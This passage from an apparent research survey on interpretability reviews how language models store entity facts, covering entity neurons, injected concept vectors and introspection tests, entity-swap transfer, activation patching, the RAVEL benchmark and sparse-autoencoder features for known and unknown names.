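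Michelle Obama would be a better control than Trump, whose name has no word in common with Barack Obama's. If suppressing the neuron harms recall about her as much as recall about Barack Obama, the neuron probably responds to the surname. The neuron shared by Madrid and Atlético de Madrid passed the ablation checks for both, so suppressing it affects recall about the city as well as the club.

Mixed names such as "Donald Obama" would also be useful tests, because a neuron adds up the evidence for its pattern. One that responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" may also respond to "Tim Jordan". If the description "the 44th president of the United States" activates Obama's neuron, the neuron is responding to more than his name.

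Finding a neuron that responds only to one person would show that the model recognises him, but not which facts it has stored about him. The injection experiment comes closer to testing facts because the model has to answer a question. But it uses only two questions per entity and mostly checks the first token of the answer, which Yona and colleagues warn can reflect a loose association between words. A stronger test would ask many questions about one person, each with a different answer, and check whether activating the same neuron at the same strength makes the model answer each one correctly.

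### One neuron or many

There probably aren't enough neurons for every entity to have its own. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, explains that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't represent each concept separately. Instead, each concept is spread over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts. Layers 0–5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, while English Wikipedia has around seven million articles. If the model has learned about even a small fraction of those subjects, most of them can't have an early neuron to themselves. Yona and colleagues' 200 entities are curated and mostly very famous, so they are among the most likely to have one.

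Even for these entities, the top neuron may not be the only one that works. Activating five neurons succeeded for just one more entity than activating one did, so the other four add little when the top neuron is included, but this doesn't show what they could do without it. Hochman and colleagues found that models often have a second set of layers that can supply the same fact, and single neurons could have substitutes too.

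A similar claim about individual neurons has already had this problem. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined small sets of neurons and confirmed that their activity predicts when a model will answer falsely. Suppressing them also changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the selection method had picked representatives from groups of neurons that behave alike, and no neuron was selected on all three question datasets. For entity cells, one could repeat the search with different prompts to see whether the same neuron ranks first, or activate the second-ranked neuron alone.

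Choosing the highest-scoring neuron out of hundreds of thousands also exaggerates how selective it is. In one of their models, Wu and colleagues found neurons whose activity differed by about six standard deviations between the target concept and other material. On new data, the difference fell to about two, and for several concepts it was smaller than the difference for made-up concepts used as a control.

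Wu and colleagues also tried fixing the most selective neuron for a concept at a high value. The text deteriorated, but the concept didn't appear. It did appear when they added a direction to the whole hidden state. They computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. In one example, a direction for Paris turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent.

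Yona and colleagues' injection experiment may have given a different result because its prompt already contains a question with an X where the name belongs, and the other neurons in that layer have average values for an entity. In that setting, a single neuron may be enough to determine which entity the question is about, whereas bringing an entity into unrelated text takes a change across many neurons.

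## Concept vectors built from "Tell me about" prompts

Wu and colleagues built their direction for Paris from a set of sentences about the city. Lindsey (2026) used only one short prompt per concept in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether Anthropic's Claude models can report changes to their own hidden states. The method also works for names, so it is a quick way to compute a contrast vector for a person.

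### How the recipe works

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the hidden state at the colon that introduces the reply, the last token before the model starts to write. The average state for 100 other words, such as "desks", "honey" and "justice", is the baseline:

d(bread) = h(bread) − (1/100) × [h(desks) + h(honey) + … + h(justice)]

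Lindsey adds each vector back at the layer it came from. In Claude Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

All the prompts share the words "Tell me about" and the punctuation, and in each one a reply is about to begin. Under the additive assumption, these shared features contribute equally to every hidden state and to the average, so subtracting the average cancels them. Averaging also reduces the problem that arose with Selma Lagerlöf as the only baseline, because each baseline word now contributes only a hundredth of what the model associates with it.

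The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of the word "bread" itself, since no baseline prompt contains it. At the colon, the model may also be preparing to start its reply with "Bread is", and whatever makes those words likely would stay in the vector too. Lindsey warns that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

Even more remains in the vector for a person's name. Lindsey also made vectors for 50 famous people, including Jane Austen. The 100 baseline words are all common nouns, so subtracting their average from Austen's hidden state leaves everything that distinguishes a person from a thing. Using the other 49 people as the baseline would remove most of this. The vector would still contain her name and most of what distinguishes her as a novelist, because only two of the others, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, are known mainly for their novels.

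The open-ended request has one advantage over a prompt such as "Jane Austen was born in", which directs the model towards a single attribute. "Tell me about Jane Austen" could bring several attributes into the hidden state at once, though perhaps only those the model needs to begin its reply. (Experiments that swap one entity for another use the same kind of request.)

### Adding the vectors to Claude

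Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly.

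With 50 random words, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but also had some success with famous people and countries.

The relevant evidence of a vector's content is that the model names the right word. Its claim to have detected something reveals little about that content. At a suitable strength, vectors with their signs reversed produced such claims roughly as often, although the reverse of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning. The concepts that the model then named followed no clear pattern. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that adding a vector to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, only made "yes" more likely in general. It raised the score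 for "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1, but a model could detect a disturbance without being able to identify its meaning.

### Whether naming the word shows more than the word

A vector can make a word more likely without containing anything else about the concept. If it only raises the score for "bread", a model that has just written "The thought is about" will probably continue with "bread". In one of Lindsey's failed trials, the vector for "ocean" influenced the text in this way. The model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

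Two studies of open models measured detection and naming separately. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested 500 concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in two much larger models. For Gemma, the table gives the results at one layer and a moderate strength. For the other two models, it gives the highest rates at any layer, excluding incoherent replies.

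| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Also named the concept | False claims without a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the vector makes them more likely to talk about it.

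Two further experiments with Qwen support this explanation. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector at the end of the question. Claims of detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when they had added the vector to the middle or later layers. In the earlier layers they tested, stopping made no significant difference, so some information about the concept must have survived from the question. In the second, they measured how far into the reply the concept appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer, so the vector seems to need time to overcome the default answer.

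Macar and colleagues started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. The model named the concept more often when they added the vector at later layers, whereas claims of detection were most frequent with middle layers. One would expect this if the model names the concept mostly by converting the vector into a word, with little further processing. They also identified components that push the model towards answering "No" and that normally become less active when the vector is added. When they reset these components to their activity without the vector, claims of detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

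The vectors may contain more than words. In Gemma, the vector for "granite" activated components associated with geological terms, and the one for "bread" activated components associated with food. In one of Lindsey's examples, the vector for "secrecy" led Opus 4.1 to write about "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" without using the word itself. That vector therefore carried some of the concept's meaning, or at least made words with similar meanings more likely.

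Details that follow the word are harder to draw conclusions from. With the vector for "constellations", Opus 4.1 first named the concept and then mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. Once "constellations" is in the text, the model can produce examples from the word itself, as it would in any conversation. For the same reason, a biography of Jane Austen that follows her name is not evidence that the vector contained biographical facts.

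The vectors also contain material that has little to do with any particular concept. Macar and colleagues found that 18.4% of the variation among their 500 vectors lay along a single direction. This direction was almost the same as the difference between the average vector for concepts that Gemma often detected and the average for those it rarely detected. Moving one way along it raised the scores of "facts" and "knowledge", and moving the other way raised those of "confused" and "ambiguous". They suggest that the direction reflects something like confidence. If vectors for people differ in the same way, two of them could be similar because the model is equally confident about both people, regardless of what it knows about each.

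### Whether differences between vectors match real relations

Comparing several vectors with one another is a stricter test than naming, because unrelated word labels would not be expected to reproduce the order of temperatures. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this order in words for states of water. If "boiling water" is to "icy water" as 100 °C is to 1 °C, the water vectors should differ from one another in the same pattern as the temperature vectors do.

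They call the difference between two concept vectors a move:

move from icy to boiling = v(boiling water) − v(icy water)

Suppose the move from the water phrase for 1 °C to the one for 100 °C is more like the move from "cold water" to "hot water" than the move from "cool water" to "warm water". Then the move from 1 to 100 °C should also be more like the move from 8 to 55 °C than the move from 15 to 35 °C. Cowley and colleagues measured the similarity of every pair of moves among the water phrases, did the same for the matching temperatures, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. They did not compare water vectors directly with temperature vectors for this score.

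Working with differences has another benefit for Lindsey's vectors, because the average over the baseline words drops out:

[h(boiling water) − average] − [h(icy water) − average] = h(boiling water) − h(icy water)

The choice of baseline words therefore can't affect the result, as long as nobody rescales the vectors first.

Cowley and colleagues used 18 water words, which gave 49 moves from colder to warmer. To measure chance agreement, they repeatedly shuffled which word belonged to which temperature. In Gemma 2 2B, the correct pairing scored 0.62, and the shuffled pairings averaged 0.31. Chance agreement is well above zero because two moves that share a starting point or endpoint are similar under any pairing.

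They also compared professions, matching roles such as doctor with lawyer and patient with client. The next table shows why the correlation means little unless it is compared with the shuffled pairings.

| Comparison | Agreement | Shuffled pairings that did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Water words and Celsius | 0.62 | at most 0.02% |
| Water words and Fahrenheit | 0.62 | 0.1% |
| Medicine and dentistry | 0.92 | 0.3% |
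| Medicine and law | 0.84 | 14.9% |
| Law and real estate | 0.81 | 47.3% |

Only two of the ten pairs of professions did better than chance at the usual 5% significance level. Cowley and colleagues think this may be because the professions are too similar for differences to isolate the roles.

They also tested three metaphors. Words for war matched words for argument ("attack" with "criticise"), and words for size matched words for importance, at all four layers tested in each of three models. The match between food and ideas ("digest" with "comprehend") was fragile, and removing a single pair made it non-significant at one layer of Gemma. The temperature result held at all nine layers in all three models. When they compared the vectors themselves instead of the moves, they still found the temperature pattern but did not find the matches for argument and ideas in Gemma and one of the larger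 models.

The water and temperature vectors have similar arrangements, but the differences between vectors point in different directions in the two sets. For Celsius, the difference between two water vectors and the difference between the corresponding temperature vectors had an average cosine of only 0.07, so there is no common "warmer" direction to add to either set. Cowley and colleagues point out that their method doesn't show whether the model uses this arrangement.

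The source of the vectors is a bigger limitation for questions about stored knowledge. Cowley and colleagues built the vectors from written texts instead of "Tell me about" prompts. For each concept, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of 72 texts that feature it and subtracted the average for texts that don't. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the texts about water. These contain no numerical temperatures, but the sample text about snow mentions "the crisp, clean scent of winter" and the customers' coats, so part of the agreement could come from Gemini's descriptions rather than from what Gemma had stored about snow. Also, 21 of the 49 moves are between phrases such as "cold water" and "hot water", which state the temperature in words. Repeating the test with vectors from "Tell me about snow" would remove the descriptions, and leaving out the phrases with adjectives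 would remove the stated temperatures.

### Testing a vector for a named person

The same comparison could show whether vectors for people carry facts. One could make "Tell me about" vectors for a few dozen famous writers and check whether the differences between them match the differences between their years of birth. Names give some clue to when a person lived, so the test needs a second group of writers with similar names and known birth years who are too obscure for the model to have learned about. If the agreement is much higher for the famous writers, the names alone can't explain it. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for other kinds of facts.

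A more direct test uses several questions about one person, with "X" in place of the name, as suggested above for entity cells. With Jane Austen's vector added at one fixed strength, the model should complete "X was born in the village of" with "Steventon", "X died in the city of" with "Winchester" and "X's sister was called" with "Cassandra". General talk about English novelists would rarely include these answers, and they should count only if the model gives them before writing Austen's name.

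Even then, the vector might work only as a substitute for the name. If it identifies Austen, later layers can retrieve "Steventon" from the model's parameters as they would if the prompt contained "Jane Austen". The experiment would show that the model has stored the fact, but not that the vector contains it. Switching off the MLPs in the layers after the vector is added could help separate these possibilities, since MLPs appear to do most of the retrieval in many models. If "Steventon" still becomes more likely than other English villages, while a vector that only makes the words "Jane Austen" likely has no such effect, the fact was probably already in the vector. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because switching off the MLPs could also prevent the model from turning a fact in the vector into an answer.

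## Swapping one entity for another and transferring the change

Adding Jane Austen's vector to a question about "X" can show whether the model answers correctly, but not how close its response is to the one it would give if the question named her. To measure this directly, Chen and colleagues replace one real entity with another in a question, record how the hidden states change, and add that change to a different question about the original entity. They also replace the entity in the text of the second question, which shows what the transferred change should do.

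### Recording a change and adding it to another question

One of their examples uses two pieces of software, SLIB and JDeveloper. The developer of JDeveloper is Oracle Corporation, and its programming language is Java. The target question is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?", and the aim is to predict how the model's response changes when JDeveloper takes SLIB's place:

1. Run the model on two source questions, such as "What is the programming language for SLIB?", once with each name.
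2. Halfway through the layers, subtract the hidden states for SLIB from those for JDeveloper, token by token.
3. Average the differences from the two source questions, giving more weight to the question whose final hidden state is more like the target's.
4. Add the result to the hidden states of the target question, which still names SLIB, and run the remaining layers.

The result is a list of contrast vectors, one for each token from the name onwards. The two names have the same number of tokens, but the questions can differ in length, so the method stretches or compresses the list to fit the target.

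Both source questions ask about the programming language, so the model doesn't need to identify JDeveloper's developer to answer them. If the transfer still works, the change must be useful for questions other than the one it came from.

Chen and colleagues also try two alternatives. One skips the target's remaining layers and adds the change in the source questions' output scores directly to the target's scores. The other transfers the change for a different pair of entities, such as Apache Derby and OpenLayers. If the method worked only because it disturbed the model, the wrong pair would work equally well.

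### How much of the change carries over

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers, both of them true of JDeveloper. In the developer question, the answer contrast is

contrast = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java)

and c is the amount by which the contrast changes when JDeveloper replaces SLIB:

c = contrast with JDeveloper − contrast with SLIB

The error is the distance between the predicted and the actual c. The no-change error is the error from predicting that nothing changes, so it equals the average size of the actual change. Errors are measured in nats, the unit based on the natural logarithm. A shift of one nat multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.7.

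The first experiment used 140 target questions in 35 blocks, each with two replacements and two relations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the no-change error was 2.869 nats, and transferring the hidden-state change lowered it to 1.572:

1 − 1.572 / 2.869 = 45%

Adding the source questions' output changes gave an error of 2.923, and transferring the change for the wrong pair of entities gave 3.269. Both were worse than predicting no change. The improvement therefore depends on using the right entities and on letting the target question's own layers process the change. When the source questions ask about the same relation as the target, adding output changes works nearly as well as letting those layers process the change, and a dedicated test of the remaining difference failed in all six models.

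In Gemma 2, the result depended on the start token that Llama and Gemma normally place before any text. The original experiment left it out, and the transfer removed between −6% and 22% of the no-change error in the two Gemma models across three sets of questions. With the token restored, the transfer removed 58–69%. Models often direct much of their attention to the first token, and Gemma 2 works less well without its usual one. Restoring the token also makes the actual changes larger, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but without it, entity changes would have seemed hardly to transfer in Gemma at all.

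Some answers share a word with an entity's name, which could make them easy to guess. Excluding these questions brought Gemma's results without the start token close to zero and changed the other overall results by at most five points.

### The shared and the relation-selective part

Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper might make "Oracle Corporation" more likely whatever the question, much as some attention heads promote "basketball" whenever the prompt names Michael Jordan. To separate this effect from a response to the question, Chen and colleagues look at two target questions together. For the question about the programming language, they reverse the contrast, so that a positive change again means a shift towards the answer to the question. With c₁ for the developer question and c₂ for the language question, they calculate

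s = (c₁ + c₂) / 2

h = (c₁ − c₂) / 2

The relation-selective part, s, is the shift of each question towards its own answer. The shared part, h, is the shift of both questions towards the same answer.

If c₁ = +3 and c₂ = −1, the developer question moves 3 nats towards "Oracle Corporation", and the language question moves 1 nat away from "Java", which is also towards "Oracle Corporation". Then s = 1 and h = 2, so both questions share a shift of h = 2 nats towards "Oracle Corporation", and each also moves s = 1 nat towards its own answer. These shifts add up to 3 nats towards "Oracle Corporation" in the developer question and partly cancel in the language question, leaving 1 nat in the same direction.

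These formulas test the additive assumption on the model's output. If the assumption held exactly, the output would shift equally towards the same answer on both questions, so c₂ would equal −c₁ and s would be zero. The relation-selective part therefore measures the interaction between entity and question. In the first experiment, it made up from 9% (Llama 3.2 1B) to 38% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the variance in the actual changes. Wording and relation vary together in these questions, so some of the interaction may be due to wording.

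A transfer can look successful and still miss the relation-selective part. Suppose it predicts +1.9 and −2.1 in the example above. Each prediction is off by 1.1, while predicting no change would be off by 3 and 1, or 2 on average, so the transfer removes 45% of the error. It predicts the shared part perfectly, but it predicts −0.1 for the relation-selective part when the true value is 1. That error of 1.1 is 10% larger than the error of 1 from predicting no relation-selective change.

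The result was similar in Llama 3.2 1B, where the transfer removed 49% of the overall error but increased the relation-selective error by 11.4%. The table gives the percentage of each error that the transfer removed in the first 35 blocks, with negative figures where the error grew. Qwen has no start token to restore.

| Model | Overall, no start token | Overall, with start token | Relation-selective, no start token | Relation-selective, with start token |
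|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45 | – | 8.7 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49 | 57 | −11.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 68 | −9.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | – | 50.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 41 | 19.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 65 | −7.3 | 48.7 |

The increase in error in Llama 3.2 1B may be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from a 42.7% increase to a 9.9% reduction, and the error fell by 21.2% and 0.4% in two later sets of questions. The safer conclusion is that the transfer doesn't reliably reproduce the relation-selective part in the small models without a start token.

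The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the later sets, the transfer removed about 35% of their relation-selective error, while the change for the wrong pair of entities removed between −9% and 5%. This comparison matters because the main statistical test only counted the blocks that improved, so a small, constant push of every question towards its own answer would have passed that test without containing any information about JDeveloper.

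### What an open-ended request carries over

Chen and colleagues also recorded the change in "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?", which don't ask about any particular attribute. Concept vectors also use the first request. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the change from these neutral requests removed 39–45% of the error from predicting no change, compared with 42–51% for the change from questions about another relation. In a separate test on 31 blocks, the two kinds of source did not differ reliably in any of the six models. In the other four models, the neutral change also did not reliably beat predicting no change, though this test again left out the start token.

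The neutral requests allowed a further experiment, in which Chen and colleagues added the same change to the name tokens of both target questions. Because the added vectors were identical, any shift towards each question's own answer had to come from how the model used them in that question.

The relation-selective error fell in 60 to 83 of the 99 blocks, depending on the model. The average reduction ranged from 0.16 nats in Llama 3.2 1B to 1.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random vectors of the same length, and the neutral change for the other pair of entities, reduced the error by at most 0.22 nats. The right neutral change reduced the error more than both controls in all six models, although the results for Llama 3.2 1B aren't statistically significant after correcting for all 223 tests in the study.

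This is good evidence that one change can help the model answer several questions and that the later layers select the information relevant to each. As with Austen's vector, it doesn't show whether the change already contains the facts ("Oracle" and "Java") or only identifies JDeveloper.

Blocking attention helps show how the information reaches the answer, but it doesn't settle this question. When the answer positions could no longer attend to the name tokens, only 3–15% of the transferred effect remained in the Qwen and Llama models, but more than half remained in the Gemma models. In Gemma, much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other words.

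### Probabilities and written answers

These results all come from scoring answers supplied in advance. Chen and colleagues also let the models write their own answers by always choosing the most probable token. The transferred change produced the same answer as the real replacement for only 5% of the targets in Llama 3.2 1B and 23% in Gemma 2 9B, with the other models in between. This test is strict because it counts a differently worded answer with the same meaning as a failure.

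With the transferred change, the most probable first token was the same as after the real replacement in 77–89% of cases, compared with 13–44% without it. One possible reason is that models often begin an answer by repeating the entity's name, so a change that carried only the name could produce the same first token.

The models also rarely give the answers used for scoring. In the small models without the start token, the median total probability of these answers was between about 10⁻⁸·⁴ and 10⁻⁴·⁶. Even with the real replacement, the written answer included a correct answer in only 11–39% of cases. Chen and colleagues chose the questions without checking whether the models could answer them, so many may concern facts that the models never learned.

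The cases most relevant to studying stored knowledge are those where actually replacing the entity leads to a correct answer. In these cases, the transferred change also led to a correct answer 28–81% of the time, depending on the model. The unchanged question about the original entity produced the same answer 14–31% of the time, presumably because some answers are common. The transfer raised the rate from 31% to 81% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, based on only 42 cases, and from 27% to 28% in Llama 3.2 1B.

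### Why a single vector loses part of the change

The transferred change contains a separate vector for each token, whereas concept vectors reduce an entity to one. To see what this reduction loses, Chen and colleagues tested 90 ways of using a single vector. They varied where the vector came from, how many prompts they averaged, which tokens they added it to and how strongly. For each model, they chose the best version on the first 35 blocks and tested it on the other 64. The competing method copied the change token by token across the entity's name and also adjusted the words after the name.

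| Model | Error removed by the best single vector | Error removed by the token-aligned change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.1% | 69.8% |

The token-aligned change did better in every model, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Llama 3.1 8B. After correction for all the tests in the study, the difference was no longer significant in Qwen2.5-7B either, but it remained significant in the other four models.

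The likely reason is that the hidden states at different name tokens contain different information. In "Pietro Mennea", the state at "Piet" can't depend on later tokens, but the state at "nea" can reflect the whole name. If another athlete with a four-token name replaces him, the change at the first token reflects only the difference between the names' first tokens, while the change at the last token can reflect differences between the athletes. Adding the last token's change to all four tokens puts information at the earlier tokens that the model wouldn't normally have there, and omits the changes that belong there. Adding it only to the last token leaves the first three states as they were for Mennea's name, and later layers can still attend to them.

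The simplest single-vector method adds the change at the name's last token to every token from the name onwards. Its predictions were worse than predicting no change in all six models, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B its error was 3.4 times the no-change error. Averaging the vector over sixteen prompts instead of using one pair did not detectably improve the predictions, so noise from a particular prompt is probably not the main problem.

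The token-aligned change also covers the words after the name, which gives it an advantage. When Chen and colleagues limited both methods to the name tokens, its error was still 0.30–0.49 nats lower. The comparison with the best of the 90 vectors is less clear because the methods also differ in direction, strength and the tokens they cover.

The search for entity cells likewise reads only the last name token. *HyperDAS* (2025), which presents an automated method for finding concepts in hidden states, notes that information about an entity isn't always concentrated there. If a vector from that token fails to bring out a fact, the model may still have stored it, and the information may lie at other tokens.

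A change can match the real replacement more closely without containing more facts. Copying the token changes at the model's input removes 100% of the error, because it amounts to typing the new name, while copying them halfway through the layers removes 46–70%. A researcher who chose the layer with the best score would choose the input, where the change contains only the name.

### Swapping whole hidden states

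Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, replace hidden states instead of adding a difference to them. They treat recall as a function that takes the entity as input and returns the answer, with the relation determining what the function does. They use causal tracing to find the hidden states that play each part. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers, the entity's states are at the name tokens in layers 0–14, the relation's are at the relation words in layers 0–10, and the answer's are at the final token in layers 15–31.

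Wang and Xu then swap these states between two prompts and compare the result with that of changing the text. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the language of Japan. Putting the second prompt's entity states into the first should produce "Tokyo", and putting in its relation states instead should produce "French". According to Chen and colleagues' summary, swapping the entity's states has largely the same effect as changing the name in the text, even when the other prompt is about a different relation.

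This sounds more successful than removing about half of the no-change error. The choice between replacing states and adding a difference doesn't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues tried both on the name tokens and found that neither worked reliably better. But the measures aren't directly comparable, and the facts differ. Wang and Xu kept only facts that the model already answered correctly.

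### When the entity affects the answer

A contrast vector can also come from the final token, but information about the entity arrives there late. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used activation patching to find out when it arrives in four models with up to eight billion parameters. The prompts covered eight relations, including capitals, languages, past tenses and chemical symbols.

In the first test, Agarwal copied a hidden state from a prompt about one country into the same prompt about another. Copying the state at the country's name changed the answer in 90–100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% in the late layers. Copying the state at the final token changed it in about 2.4% of cases in the early layers and 88–97% in the late layers. The effect shifted from the country's name to the final token around layers 18–20 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and at layer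 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Information about the relation took effect at the final token 10 to 16 layers earlier. To check that this information was separate from the entity, Agarwal copied the final token's state from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. At the most effective layer in each model, the model gave the "French" type of answer in 79–86% of cases and the "Japanese" type in at most 11%, which indicates that the copied state carried the question about language but not the country it came from.

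This means a contrast vector from the final token in the middle layers may contain little about the entity, however much the model knows. In later layers, the final token contains more about the entity, but this information is tied to the question. Chen and colleagues found that, seven-eighths of the way through the layers, transferring the target question's own changes at the tokens after the name removed 62–90% of the error measured with no change transferred. Changes from questions about another relation removed far less. For example, a late state from the question about JDeveloper's programming language is likely to contain "Java", which doesn't help in naming the developer.

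Agarwal concludes that the model has the knowledge earlier and routes the information late. However, the high success rate in the first few layers doesn't show that the model has already retrieved a fact. Replacing the state for "France" with the state for "Japan" that early is almost the same as changing the word, and all the layers that retrieve the capital come later.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

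In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. This can help show whether a transferred state is more than a substitute for the entity's name.

For example, they run Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the hidden state at the city's last token. The replacement comes from a generic sentence about another city, "Tokyo is a large city", or from a question about it. If the part they replaced encodes the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". With the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". Two scores measure this:

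- **Cause:** the share of replacements that change the chosen attribute to the new entity's value.
- **Isolation:** the share that leave the other attributes as they were.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Replacing the whole state should change everything, so even if it worked perfectly it would score about 50% (100% for cause, 0% for isolation). Doing nothing would also score about 50% if the model's original answers were all correct.

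Huang and colleagues tested cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. On entities that the methods had not trained on, replacing the whole state scored 40.5% and sparse autoencoders scored 48.6%. The best method, which learns a small set of directions from examples of both successful changes and successful isolation, scored 60.1%, and 65.6% on new prompts about familiar entities. These are modest gains over doing nothing, but the average includes attributes that differ greatly in how well they separate. Language could be separated from continent but not from country, and latitude could not be separated from longitude. The model may infer language from country, so changing the language answer wouldn't require a separate stored fact.

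*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the part of this test on the country, continent and language of cities. It reports that methods can generally separate these attributes, though less well in Llama 3, and that replacing the full state fails completely. Huang and colleagues examined only the last token of each name, so better separation may be possible with the other tokens.

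When the swap changes the continent but not the language, the replaced part can't simply encode the name "Tokyo", because the name would change both. For the country attribute, the directions found in early layers didn't work for new cities. The cause score became fairly high from layer 8, and the isolation score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. We would expect this if the early state mostly identifies the city and later layers add the attributes. However, the test doesn't distinguish a recalled attribute from a guess based on the name.

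## Comparing known names with unknown names

Tests that swap Paris for Tokyo compare two known entities, so stored facts about the second entity also affect the result, as they did when Selma Lagerlöf was the baseline for Astrid Lindgren. The model has almost no stored facts about an unknown name, so comparing known names with unknown ones may show whether it has stored anything about an entity at all.

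"Knowing" an entity can mean recognising its name, having stored some facts about it, or having stored a particular fact. A model could recognise the name Astrid Lindgren without having stored any facts about her, or know that she wrote children's books without having stored her birthplace.

### Sorting names by the model's own answers

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, at least 7,400 of each. They asked two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, about each entity's attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

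They acknowledge that a model can correctly guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or know facts they didn't ask about. The rule is also easier to pass for films, which have up to six attributes (such as director, genre and cast), than for players, who have only three (birthplace, birth date and teams). If a model had a 20% chance of guessing each attribute, it would get at least two right for 34% of films with six attributes but only 10% of players.

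### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for differences between the two groups. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a long, learned list. Their training penalises using many directions at once, so only a few have a non-zero weight for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature and its weight the feature's activation. They interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

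At the last name token, Ferrando and colleagues recorded how often each feature was active and calculated a separation score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that work for every type of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest minimum. In this example with invented scores, they would choose feature B, although feature A has the higher average:

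| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Feature B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and the same search found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

This baseline avoids a weakness in the search for entity cells, which compared the last token of a name with whatever word ended a generic fragment. Here both groups contain names of the same type, placed in the same wording and measured at the same position. But known names are also more common in text, so their tokens may be easier to predict, and the features might respond to predictability instead of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the predictability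 of the tokens. If they calculated the correlation over all tokens, however, it would be low anyway, because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of them.

Examples suggest that the features depend on the exact name. The unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Obama's entity cell seems less sensitive to misspellings.

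Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active for 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity feature for 53%, so at least 41% activated neither. The figures were 22% and 55% in Gemma 2 9B, and 13.4% and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The features therefore distinguish known from unknown names on average but can't reliably classify a single name.

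### Changing refusals and invented answers

The chat versions of these models sometimes decline to answer questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues steered them by adding a feature's direction to the hidden states at the last name token and at the tokens that end the user's request. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, while adding the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they added the known-entity feature.

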